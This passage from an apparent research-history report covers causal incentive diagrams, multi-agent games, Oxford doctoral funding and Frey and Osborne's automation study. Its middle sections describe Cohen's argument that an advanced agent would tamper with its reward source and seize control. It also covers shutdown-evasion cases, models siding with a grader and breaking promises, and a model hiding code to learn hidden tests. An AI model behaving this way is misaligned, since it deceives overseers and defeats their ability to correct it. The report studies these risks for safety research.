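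The formal definition rests on an unusual hypothetical. Suppose X took the value it would have had under some decision d, while everything else followed from the decision the agent really made. Everitt and colleagues write the resulting utility as U_{X_d}. An incentive to control X exists in a given situation if, for every optimal policy,

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

where E is the expected value given what the agent knows. In words, the agent's effect on X makes a difference to its utility, apart from all its other effects.

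Older work on influence diagrams used a looser notion, the value of control, which covers anything the agent would benefit from controlling if it could. An umbrella seller would benefit from controlling the weather, but nobody should expect the seller to try. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), the preprint that began the diagram work, had already argued that an incentive should help predict behaviour and so should apply only to things the agent can influence.

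### A recommender that changes its users' minds

Everitt and colleagues applied the test to a program that chooses which posts to show a user and tries to maximise clicks. The choice of posts is the decision, and clicks are the utility. The program has a model of the user's original opinions, which it consults when choosing. The posts then affect the user's opinions, and the changed opinions affect what the user clicks on. So one chain runs

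posts → changed opinions → clicks

and the program may have an incentive to change opinions. It might, for instance, stir up strong emotions because emotional users click more predictably. It has no incentive to control the user's original opinions, since no arrow leads to them from the posts.

An invented example shows how this could happen. A program shows a user one post a day for two days, and the posts must be either both calm or both angry. The user clicks on 50% of calm posts and, at first, 40% of angry ones. Seeing an angry post on the first day makes the user angrier, which raises the click rate for angry posts to 80% on the second. Calm posts earn an average of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 click and angry posts earn 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, so the policy that earns the most clicks is the one that makes the user angrier.

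The proposed remedy is to reward the program for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separate model trained to predict what the original user would click on. In the example, calm posts still score 1, but angry posts now score 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the program shows calm posts. In the diagram, the arrow from changed opinions to the utility is gone, which breaks the chain through them. The program still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it continues to choose posts that suit the user.

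This works only if the predictions are about the original user. A model trained on clicks from people who have spent a week reading angry posts would reintroduce the effect of those posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on posts offered one at a time.

Even then, the remedy removes the incentive to change users' opinions, but their opinions can still change. A user who starts out clicking on 60% of angry posts and 50% of calm ones will get angry posts under either objective, and will become angrier as a side effect. Carey's thesis defines a separate "impact incentive" that covers side effects as well as deliberate means.

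The diagrams can also show what an agent has an incentive to respond to. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy depends on it, directly or indirectly. To test for one, the designer deletes the arrows that bring the agent information it cannot use, then looks for a chain of arrows from the variable to the decision. Designers would want an agent to have an incentive to respond to a shutdown instruction but not to an applicant's race. Everitt and colleagues show how the second kind can arise by accident. In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade, so the best predictor responds to race even though race is not one of its inputs. It does not respond to gender, which has no bearing on grades in this example. Withholding the name of the school removes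 the incentive but presumably makes the predictions less accurate.

### Games between several agents

A diagram with one decision leaves out other agents with their own aims. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) studies diagrams in which every decision and utility node belongs to a particular player. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced these diagrams about twenty years earlier as an alternative to the game tree, the usual way of drawing a game in which players move in turn.

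A game tree has a separate branch for every way the game could go, so it grows very quickly, while a multi-agent diagram has one node for each variable. In one of the paper's examples, a worker who is naturally hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a company's algorithm then decides whether to hire the worker. The diagram needs one node for the hiring decision, whereas the tree needs four, one for each combination of temperament and education, plus markings to show which of them the algorithm cannot tell apart. The diagram has no arrow from temperament to the hiring decision because the algorithm cannot observe temperament, and none from university to the company's utility because the company does not care about the degree in itself. A reader of the tree would have to work out the second fact by comparing payoffs.

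A second example shows how the diagram helps to solve a game. Two self-driving taxis from rival companies choose in turn between an expensive hotel and a cheap one next door. A taxi alone at the expensive hotel earns 5, and a taxi alone at the cheap one earns 3. If both choose the expensive hotel they earn 2 each, and if both choose the cheap one they earn 1 each. (The 3 and the first 2 are the second taxi's payoffs in the paper, and the other numbers are invented.)

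Suppose the second taxi's policy is to go to the expensive hotel whatever the first taxi does. The first taxi then does best at the cheap hotel, where it earns 3 instead of 2, and the second earns 5. This is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing its policy alone. But it depends on an empty threat, because if the first taxi went to the expensive hotel, the second would earn 3 by going to the cheap one and only 2 by carrying out its threat.

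To exclude such threats, Hammond and colleagues defined a subgame for multi-agent diagrams, a part of the game that the players can solve on its own. The second taxi's decision forms a subgame because the second taxi sees where the first has parked and can choose well without knowing the first taxi's policy. But the first taxi needs to know how the second will respond. Solving the second decision first gives the sensible result, in which the second taxi always takes the empty hotel and the first therefore takes the expensive one.

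A tree would have worked just as well for this game, but in other games the diagram shows subgames that the tree does not. One of the paper's examples has four subgames in the diagram and none in the tree apart from the whole game, because the tree does not show that a player can safely ignore something it cannot see. Solving a game one subgame at a time never takes longer than solving the full tree, and is often exponentially faster. The researchers released their code so that others could use the method.

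They also adapted a stricter standard, under which a policy must remain the best response when other players occasionally make mistakes. In their example, two governments use algorithms to decide whether to launch a cyber-attack on each other. Mutual attack and mutual restraint are both equilibria, but attacking is never worse than refraining, and it is better if the other side attacks. So if each side allows for even a tiny chance that the other will attack by mistake, only mutual attack remains an equilibrium.

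### How the department became involved

The computer science department joined the work through two doctoral students, Lewis Hammond and James Fox. Alessandro Abate and Michael Wooldridge, their co-authors on the 2021 paper, supervised Fox, according to the University of Oxford's *James Fox*. Both students received funding from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public body, rather than from an existential-risk centre.

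They still had links to the centres. Fox had worked for CSER, and *Lewis Hammond*, an undated University of Oxford profile, lists Hammond as a doctoral affiliate of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Hammond and colleagues also thanked Carey for help with the paper. In late 2020 Carey and Everitt had founded a group to study incentives with causal models, now called the Causal Incentives Working Group. When FHI announced it, the group already counted this paper among its first four publications.

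| Work | DeepMind | FHI | Oxford departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and Armstrong, 2016 | Orseau | Armstrong | None |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2021 | Everitt, Langlois, Ortega, Legg | Carey | Carey, as a doctoral student in statistics |
| Hammond and colleagues, 2021 | Everitt | Possibly Hammond, as an affiliate | Hammond, Fox, Abate, Wooldridge (computer science) |
| *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, 2023 | Everitt | Carey, until July 2022 | Hammond, Fox, Abate, Wooldridge (computer science); Carey (statistics) |

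Eric Langlois was also at the University of Toronto. Carey began the statistics doctorate in 2020 with funding from Open Philanthropy. *Agent Incentives* also had a grant from CFI. FHI had won part of CFI's Leverhulme funding in 2016, so the grant may have reached the project through Oxford.

The 2021 paper on games is a doubtful case of joint work by this report's definition, because FHI affiliates did not necessarily receive money from FHI. The 2023 paper is a much better case. It connected the work on incentives to the work on games by giving the arrows in multi-agent diagrams a causal meaning, and Carey was at FHI until the year before it came out. Ideas clearly passed from FHI and DeepMind to the department. By July 2023, the working group had thirteen members, five of them at Oxford and two at DeepMind, according to a list in Carey, Fox and Everitt's slides, *Towards Causal Foundations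 of Safe AI* (2023).

Carey and Everitt also returned to the off-switch problem that year. Their "shutdown games" include failures that Orseau and Armstrong had not modelled, such as an AI system influencing whether its overseer gives the shutdown instruction, or leaving copies of itself running. They proved that an obedient and cautious system will not harm a vigilant overseer, though vigilance is difficult when the overseer knows less than the system.

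### Knowing the right diagram

All these results depend on the diagram being correct. If the designers of the recommender had not realised that posts change opinions, they would have left out that arrow, and a program that manipulates its users would have passed the test.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledged this, but replied that the causal relationships often follow directly from how the designers build the agent and its objective. This is a good answer for some arrows, because designers decide what the agent observes and what earns it reward, so they should know which arrows lead into those nodes. But whether posts change opinions is a fact about people, and designers can't determine it from the agent's design.

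The reply therefore supports the remedy better than the diagnosis. The designers control the arrow from changed opinions to reward, and rewarding predicted clicks removes it. The remedy should work however posts affect opinions, as long as the predictions don't depend on those effects.

The tests also show only that an incentive may exist, not how strong it is, and they describe optimal policies, which real training may not produce. Carey's thesis contains no experiments on AI systems.

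Later researchers have tried to rely less on hand-drawn diagrams. In *Discovering Agents* (2023), Zachary Kenton, formerly of OATML, worked with Everitt and others on a causal test for whether a system contains an agent, which the Causal Incentives Working Group presents as a route to better models. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) introduces games in which the players are unsure of the causal structure. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a procedure for adding the utility nodes and their arrows to a causal graph, which removes some of the guesswork but still requires someone to supply the graph.

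In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), the language model agent itself draws a causal influence diagram of its task, uses it when choosing actions, and revises it as it gets more information. People can inspect the diagram, but because the same model produces both the diagram and the behaviour, any mistake the model makes about the task is likely to affect both.

Other recent work questions whether a single agent is the right unit of analysis. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that a single-agent diagram treats everything outside the agent as chance, although real systems act among people and other machines. It illustrates this by adding a second mouse to the textbook example of a mouse seeking cheese. Multi-agent diagrams are the obvious response, and researchers have continued to extend them. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete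 Information MAIDs* (2025) deals with players' beliefs about one another's beliefs, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) builds on the Oxford group's causal games.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes the more practical criticism that the graphical criteria only describe the incentives an agent already has. It proposes installing incentives in a personal AI agent while it runs and measuring whether they change what the agent does.

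*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, including Everitt, 2026) uses the diagrams to prove an impossibility result about training an AI system to report honestly what it believes about things its developers cannot observe. In the paper's example, a system reads measurements of temperature, rain and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Nobody records sunshine, so the developers can judge an answer about sunshine only by what they infer from the measurements.

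A system that reports its own best guess and one that reports whatever the developers would judge to be true could do equally well in training. Their answers are the same as long as the developers judge correctly, but may differ later, for instance if a jammed instrument misleads the developers but not the system. Friedl and colleagues proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The theorem does not cover methods that also examine the system's internal workings.

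## Doctorates shared between FHI and Oxford departments

Hammond and Fox, who brought Oxford's computer science department into the work on incentives, did their doctorates with public money. In 2018 FHI launched a scholarship to pay for doctorates itself. An Oxford doctorate, or DPhil, takes several years, so a scholarship could connect FHI to a machine learning group for much longer than a joint paper usually did.

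### A place first, then the money

The Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme offered up to eight awards to students starting in the 2019–20 academic year. Candidates first applied to an Oxford department by its January deadline. After the departments had made their offers, FHI invited recommended candidates to apply for the scholarship. Winners received full funding, office space at FHI and the chance to take part in the Research Scholars Programme, a two-year scheme for young researchers who wanted to try out new areas.

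Under this system, the department decided whether a candidate was good enough to do research in its subject, and FHI decided whether the research would help humanity's long-term prospects. FHI therefore did not need its own machine learning professor to judge applicants in that field, but it could choose only among people a department had already accepted.

The awards gave no priority to machine learning. FHI invited applications in computer science, economics, international relations, mathematics, philosophy and public policy. Sandberg recalls scholars from nearly every academic division, including law, clinical medicine and zoology as well as engineering and computer science. *Open Positions at FHI* offered only "a small number" of awards.

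In February 2020 FHI received $939,263 from Open Philanthropy specifically for doctorates, under the grant *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions*. Split among eight students, that would be about $117,000 each. Open Philanthropy also lists grants of $1.6 million and $3.1 million to FHI's Research Scholars Programme, about five times as much in total.

The first scholars started in autumn 2019, so they can have had only about two terms in the office before the pandemic forced them to work from home. The Faculty's 2020 freeze covered fundraising as well as hiring.

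### Money, a desk and a supervisor

A centre can fund a doctorate, give the student workspace, or provide a supervisor. Only a supervisor has a formal role in directing the research. When the Future of Humanity Institute opened applications, it left supervision to the departments.

A desk at FHI was still useful to a student who came for the money, because they could pick up a research question there. Sandberg describes research meetings with standing room only, and says he often failed to reach his own office because he got drawn into conversations on the way. Visitors joined in too, including Shahar Avin and Jan Leike, who were both at a discussion of AI safety in FHI's seminar room in January 2018.

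At least three doctoral students in technical subjects had a documented tie to FHI:

| Student | Department | Tie to FHI | Funding | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Cohen | Engineering | Counted among its staff by Sandberg | Unclear | How advanced reinforcement learning agents would behave, and how to make them safe |
| Ryan Carey | Statistics | Research fellow, 2018 to 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Incentives in causal models |
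| Lewis Hammond | Computer science | Doctoral affiliate | Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council | Games between several agents |

None of the three is confirmed to have held the scholarship. Carey began his doctorate in 2020, the year of the foundation's grant for new DPhil positions, so his funding may have come through FHI or directly from the foundation. Fox does not belong in the table because his known tie was to CSER.

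Cohen's supervisor was Michael Osborne, the engineering professor who had worked on automation and jobs. Sandberg lists both men among the FHI staff who were asked to address parliament. He must be using "staff" loosely, since Osborne's main post was in engineering, but the list does suggest that FHI regarded both as its own. After Oxford, Cohen became a postdoctoral researcher with Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley.

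### Cohen's magic box

Cohen and Osborne published "Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" in 2022 with Marcus Hutter, who is known for a mathematical theory of ideally intelligent agents. They argued that a sufficiently advanced agent trained to maximise reward would probably try to take control of whatever delivers the reward, with disastrous results for people. Cohen explained the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

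Nobody can measure how good the world is, so he began by imagining a magic box that does it perfectly and displays the answer as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent knows nothing about the world at first and has to learn which actions make the number rise.

At least two hypotheses explain every reward the agent has received so far:

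- The reward is the number on the box. Cohen called this the distal model, because the box is further from the agent's computer.
- The reward is the number that the camera sees. He called this the proximal model.

The two numbers have always been the same, so past data can't separate the hypotheses. But the agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so the agent can rule out the hypothesis that the reward is the number on the box.

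From then on, improving the world is only a roundabout way of getting reward. The agent would do better to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. People would try to stop it when they noticed, so it would also have to prevent them from interfering.

### Six assumptions

The conclusion depends on six assumptions, which in Cohen's account are roughly these:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
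2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, which includes running tests when the information is worth the cost.
3. It does not start out believing that the distal model is vastly more likely than the proximal one.
4. Tests are cheap.
5. The agent's range of actions is wide enough that some course of action would let it take over.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent at any game that it is possible to win.

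An invented calculation shows how the first four fit together. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to the proximal model, g the extra reward per step that it could get by controlling what the camera sees, N the number of future steps it cares about, and c the reward it gives up to run the test. If the test settles the matter, it is worth running when

p × g × N > c

Suppose the box would otherwise show 0.6 at every step, so that g is 0.4, and the test loses the agent 2 units of reward. If p is 10%, the test is worthwhile for any agent that counts rewards over more than 50 steps, but not for one that counts only its next five rewards. If p is one in a billion, the agent would have to count rewards over more than five billion steps.

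Cohen's own examples of where the argument fails follow the same pattern. For a program that plays only chess, the idea that reward comes from winning is very simple. The rival idea, that the program exists on a planet where a computer simulates the game and could be tampered with, is so much more complicated that p would be tiny. The program would also have trouble testing it, since it can only move pieces. By contrast, an agent that runs a business or a laboratory needs a detailed model of computers and cameras to do its job, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

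The agent could still have a proximal model even if the designers told it that tampering does not count. If they covered the camera during training, for instance, and pressed a button that marked the resulting rewards as invalid, the agent would be left with a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward is what the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the button. Cohen thought it might be possible to make the proximal model so complicated that an agent would never take it seriously, and wanted others to investigate.

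Cohen argued that the agent would have reason to take over the world even if it could seal itself in a room with its piece of paper, because its objective has no stopping point. If it has already raised its chance of permanent maximum reward to 1 − 10⁻⁶, it will still spend energy to raise it to 1 − 10⁻⁷, perhaps by building defences against comets. People need some of the same energy to grow food. Writing a high number into its own memory would not be enough either, because the agent would still have to stop anyone from switching the computer off the next day.

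He was equally doubtful about using other AI systems as guards. If the guards also maximise reward, the advanced agent can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they have no reason to refuse. This reply is weaker than the rest because it assumes the guards trust the offer and share the flaw they are guarding against. Designers could try to build guards that do not.

The fifth assumption is probably the hardest to assess, because it concerns how vulnerable the world is rather than how agents reason. Cohen acknowledged that people and groups who had tried to take over the world found it very difficult. The argument also applies only to agents that look far ahead, and developers can choose how far ahead their agents look. He agreed that a sufficiently short-sighted agent should not behave this way.

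Cohen used the assumptions partly to look for agents that violate them. He had already designed an agent that violates the second, and thought this could make it safe. At the time of the interview, he was finding it difficult to get pessimistic reinforcement learning, in which an agent is cautious about what it does not know, to work in practice. LawZero's *Michael Cohen* describes his research as mostly a search for agents that violate the assumptions, "with some success". He was still working on agent safety in 2026, when *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cited the paper with Hutter and Osborne.

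The 2022 paper is joint work by this report's definition if Sandberg is right to count Cohen as FHI staff. It is a borderline case of technical output because it argues from explicit assumptions but does not prove a theorem or test a system.

### Whether trained agents pursue reward

Alex Turner had objected to arguments of this kind in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). When a designer rewards a robot for picking up rubbish, the reward strengthens the processes in the robot that led to it, such as recognising rubbish, looking for it and putting it away. The trained robot may therefore want to pick up rubbish without wanting reward. Turner predicted that agents trained this way would not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake.

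Cohen's interviewer compared this to dog breeding. Someone who breeds from the dog that does a trick best in each litter will eventually have dogs that do it very well, although no dog has ever had a treat or knows that anyone was selecting.

Cohen had two replies. The first was that an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games cannot start with the right goal for each, so it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. The agent may be able to interfere with that observation, whatever it is. The second was that an agent that is not trying to collect reward is very unlikely to collect far more of it than any person could. He accepted that a chess program might "just want to win at chess", but said this was another way of describing an agent that gives almost no weight to the proximal model. In his terms, Turner's robot violates the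 third assumption.

The remaining disagreement is about what kind of agent training produces. If training produces an agent with fixed aims, Turner is right and the agent has no reason to test the camera. Cohen's argument could apply if the agent instead keeps looking for signs of what will earn reward. His video game example is convincing for agents that have to learn new goals as they work, but less obviously relevant to a chatbot, which receives no reward while people use it and takes its goals from their instructions.

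Language models also weaken one of Turner's original arguments, as he has since accepted. He had argued that an agent has no knowledge of reward when training begins, so there are no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. But a language model is pretrained on a lot of text about reward before reinforcement learning starts.

### An experiment on beliefs about the grader

The question is hard to settle by watching a model, because seeking a high score from the grader (the automated process that scores its answers) and doing what its developers intended look identical whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader. The researchers came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems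 for dangerous behaviour.

The researchers trained models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that took the false belief for granted. Just telling a model what the grader wants does not work well, because a capable model may suspect a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 suspected a test and gave the answer that would look good. The documents described only what the grader and others preferred, never how AI models behaved, so that a model could not just copy the behaviour.

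They made two copies of each model. In the simplest experiments, one copy learned that the grader preferred a certain coding style and that users preferred the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. If f is the style, the measure is

gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, users prefer f)

where R is how often the model uses f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The conflict matters because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it, and adopt the style for their sake. In early experiments without the conflict, this is what happened.

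To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. They also tried it on a version that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tests. The gap in the grader's favour averaged 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account, reports a much smaller change in a second cheating model, though Redwood had judged that this model had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

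The main experiment used saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies sided with the grader more than earlier ones on average. Their preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little, so they had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

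Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it could not complete its task without it. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Copy of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
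| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy had broken the promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so believing that the grader wanted the task finished did not make it dishonest. Believing that the grader wanted honesty did change its behaviour. That is worrying, because a model that keeps a promise for this reason may break it when it thinks nobody is grading.

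These results are evidence against a broad reading of Turner's objection, on which reinforcement learning only shapes habits. They also support Cohen's third assumption. The developers' intention corresponds to the number on the box and the grader's verdict to what the camera sees, and further training moved the model towards the grader's verdict.

But the experiment does not refute Turner's narrower claim. A model may follow the grader's preferences as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself, and Højmark and colleagues did not try to distinguish this from following them for their own sake. Siding with a grader is also very different from seizing control of one. Their findings apply only to the tasks they tested, and to copies of o3 without the safety training that normally comes before release.

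Cohen seems to have been wrong about weaker agents. He doubted that they would show a milder version of the problem, because people would switch off any agent that misbehaved before it could stop them. Yet Højmark and colleagues report that when the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about the hidden tests. It could not have stopped METR from switching it off. The threat of being switched off would deter only agents that expect to be caught and care a great deal about the consequences, and current models may do neither.

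### Studentships with a supervisor on each side

Osborne now co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group on AI policy and risk at the Oxford Martin School, according to the Initiative's *Robert Trager*. The Initiative offers a doctoral studentship jointly with AIMS, the doctoral training centre in autonomous systems where Fox was a student. The studentship pays fees and a living allowance for four years from October 2026, with Osborne and Trager as supervisors, according to AIMS's *Fully Funded 4-year Doctoral Studentship*. For the previous year's studentship, AIMS named only Osborne but promised a second supervisor from the Initiative for policy.

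FHI had left supervision to the department, so a scholar could in principle write a thesis without anyone at the institute reading it. The new arrangement gives the policy side a formal part in the research. It also gives the student less freedom, because the AIMS student must work on a set topic, technical AI governance and safety, whereas FHI's scholars proposed their own research in almost any subject. The suggested problems include proving how a developer trained a model and letting outsiders audit an AI system without exposing private data. Applicants normally need a very good degree in a technical subject.

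The Initiative has further funding for studentships in engineering science, computer science or AIMS, according to TSG Lab's *Vacancies*. The TSG Lab belongs to the engineering department, but Trager leads it with Fazl Barez, who heads the Initiative's work on technical governance. Ben Bucknall is one of the lab's students. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Ben Bucknall* lists him as a doctoral affiliate and a former intern in David Krueger's laboratory in Cambridge. He was also a lead author on the 2024 survey of open problems on which the AIMS project builds.

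This report does not count these doctorates as joint work, because the Initiative is not one of the three centres. The Oxford scheme closest in form to FHI's is the Institute for Ethics in AI's *DPhil Scholarships*, which provide full funding and an intellectual community for up to two students starting in 2026–27. Departments must nominate the students. Applicants may come from any discipline, but the scheme is not meant for technical theses and requires a humanities-based approach.

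## Joint statistical work on jobs and on COVID-19

Osborne and the economist Carl Frey's study of jobs appeared nine years before Osborne's paper with Cohen. It came out of the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which Sandberg counts among FHI's own projects. In 2020, FHI researchers began work on COVID-19 that led to a paper in *Science*. Both projects used statistical methods to answer questions from outside computer science, and neither was about AI safety.

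FHI clearly influenced the jobs study. Frey and Osborne thanked Armstrong, Bostrom, Dewey, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Sandberg for suggestions, and FHI hosted *The future of employment* on its website. But Frey listed his affiliation as the Oxford Martin School and Osborne listed the engineering department, so the paper is joint work only if the programme counts as part of FHI.

### From 70 occupations to 702

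In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne asked how many American jobs computers and robots could do. They used O\*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor. It describes the tasks in each occupation and scores the abilities the occupation requires.

They first worked with a group of machine learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if existing equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They allowed for tasks being simplified before they were automated, and chose only occupations whose labels they were confident about.

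To extend the labels to the rest of the 702 occupations, they then picked nine O\*NET characteristics to represent three "bottlenecks", kinds of work that they expected to remain difficult for machines. The table shows the average score for each characteristic in the occupations eventually classed as low and high risk.

| Bottleneck | Characteristic | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity | 36 | 40 |
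| | Manual dexterity | 22 | 36 |
| | Cramped work space | 19 | 31 |
| Creative intelligence | Originality | 51 | 32 |
| | Fine arts | 12 | 1.3 |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness | 51 | 37 |
| | Negotiation | 44 | 30 |
| | Persuasion | 48 | 32 |
| | Assisting and caring for others | 48 | 34 |

Each occupation also has a hidden score f for how automatable it is, which the model converts into a probability:

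P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of −2 gives 12%.

The simplest way to estimate f is logistic regression, as in the lie detector, but a weighted sum would miss a pattern in which, for example, dexterity matters only in jobs that involve little negotiation. Frey and Osborne got better results from a Gaussian process classifier, which assumes that occupations with similar characteristics probably have similar values of f. In the version they chose, the assumed correlation between two occupations takes the form

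k = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between their nine scores and ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades. At a distance of ℓ the correlation is 0.61, and at three times that distance it is only 0.01. A hand label therefore has a strong effect on similar occupations and almost none on very different ones. An occupation unlike any of the 70 gets a probability close to 50%, which is a sensible default when the model has nothing to go on.

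Osborne chose this method because it uses a small set of labels efficiently, according to the University of Oxford's *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*, a submission to the UK's 2021 assessment of university research. The method also allows for errors in the labels. For instance, the group had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the classifier gave them the opposite label because their work resembled that of occupations labelled automatable.

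To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on a random half of the 70 occupations and used it to predict the labels of the other half, repeating this 100 times. The average AUC (where 0.5 is guessing) was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for the linear model. The labels followed a pattern that the nine characteristics could capture. But they could not tell from this test whether the labels were right, because it compared the predictions only with other labels from the same group.

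### What the 47% means

Frey and Osborne called an occupation high risk if its probability of automation was above 0.7. These occupations accounted for 47% of US employment in 2010, or about 65 million jobs. Another 19% of employment was at medium risk and 33% at low risk. The high-risk group included most workers in transport and logistics, most office support staff and, more surprisingly, many people in sales, services and construction.

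The 47% is an estimate of how much existing work technology could take over, "perhaps" within "a decade or two", not a forecast of unemployment. Frey and Osborne did not try to predict wages, the price of machines, regulation or public resistance, all of which affect whether an employer automates a job. They also did not account for new jobs, or for tasks that machines might take over without replacing the worker.

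Many readers took the figure as a forecast anyway. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) protested that their study "wasn't even a prediction". They were partly to blame, since they had written in 2013 that high-probability occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". The Oxford Martin School's *Robot-proof* (2019) still called the result a startling prediction. Seven years after the paper, Frey told the New Statesman that it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

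The figure also depends heavily on the cut-off. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, recalculated it using employment data that excluded the self-employed. They got 64% with a cut-off of 0.5, 48% with the original 0.7 and 31% with 0.9. The method gives no reason to prefer 0.7 to the other two.

### Tasks or occupations

The best-known objection is that machines automate tasks rather than whole occupations. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage argued that even high-risk occupations often include many tasks that are hard to automate. On a World Bank blog, they gave the example of bookkeeping and auditing clerks, whom Frey and Osborne put at 98% risk although most also deal with people face to face. Using a survey of what individual workers did, Arntz and colleagues estimated that an average of 9% of jobs were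 automatable across 21 countries, from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. A later OECD study estimated 14%.

Osborne and Frey replied that truck drivers and cashiers do much the same work wherever they are, so differences within occupations could hardly lower the estimate from 47% to 14%. Employers can also reorganise work to suit a machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different work depending on soil and weather, yet nearly all those in rich countries eventually used tractors.

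They also objected that the 9% estimate relied on workers' sex, education and income. On that approach, a female taxi driver with a doctorate would be safer from self-driving cars than a man who had driven a taxi for decades. This is a strong objection, because any car that can replace one of them can replace both.

The 14% study did not use such characteristics, but it illustrates another problem with counting jobs above a cut-off. Its median job had a 48% chance of automation. Suppose there are ten equally large occupations. If five have a 95% probability of automation and five have 5%, half of all jobs are at high risk. If all ten have a 50% probability, none are, although the expected number of automatable occupations is five in both cases. Frey and Osborne's probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, so much of the gap between 47% and 14% may come from how close each model's probabilities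 were to those extremes.

Coelli and Borland criticised the original study severely, but they agreed that differences between workers in the same occupation did not seem to explain the 9%. They attributed it mainly to the survey data, which sorted workers into only 39 broad groups and so blurred the differences between occupations. Both lower estimates also relied on Frey and Osborne's 70 labels for what machines can do, so if those labels were wrong, none of the three figures is reliable.

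There are good reasons to doubt the labels. The group labelled 37 of the 70 occupations automatable, including accountants and auditors, whose listed tasks include interviewing staff and advising on financial systems. Coelli and Borland suspected that the machine learning researchers knew too little about the occupations and may have tended to expect large effects from their own field. The group was also told to assume that enough data was available, which left out part of the work, since many skilled people spend much of their time finding information.

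Another problem is that high-risk occupations in the table above scored higher on both measures of dexterity and on cramped conditions, all of which were supposed to protect jobs from automation. One likely reason is that manual jobs also tend to require less originality and persuasion, which carried more weight in the classifier. Coelli and Borland attributed this pattern mainly to the hand labels, because it persisted when they used simpler models.

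### What happened to the jobs

Coelli and Borland compared the probabilities with changes in US employment from 2013 to 2018 to see whether higher-risk occupations tended to grow more slowly. They did not require the probabilities to match the changes, because Frey and Osborne had not tried to forecast employment.

They did, by about 6.6 percentage points over the five years for an occupation with a probability of 1 compared with one at 0. But most of this difference disappeared once Coelli and Borland accounted for whether each occupation was routine or non-routine, and manual or cognitive, a classification economists already used. The remaining difference was 2.7 points, with a standard error of 2.9, so it could easily be due to chance. Employment in the high-risk occupations as a whole rose by about 7.4%, and the number of personal care aides, one of these occupations, nearly doubled to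 more than two million.

*Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from the American technology think tank ITIF, found a similarly weak relationship. The US economy had added 16 million jobs since 2013. Employment of insurance underwriters, which ITIF gave as the highest-risk occupation, had grown by 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists, the lowest-risk, had fallen by 8.9%.

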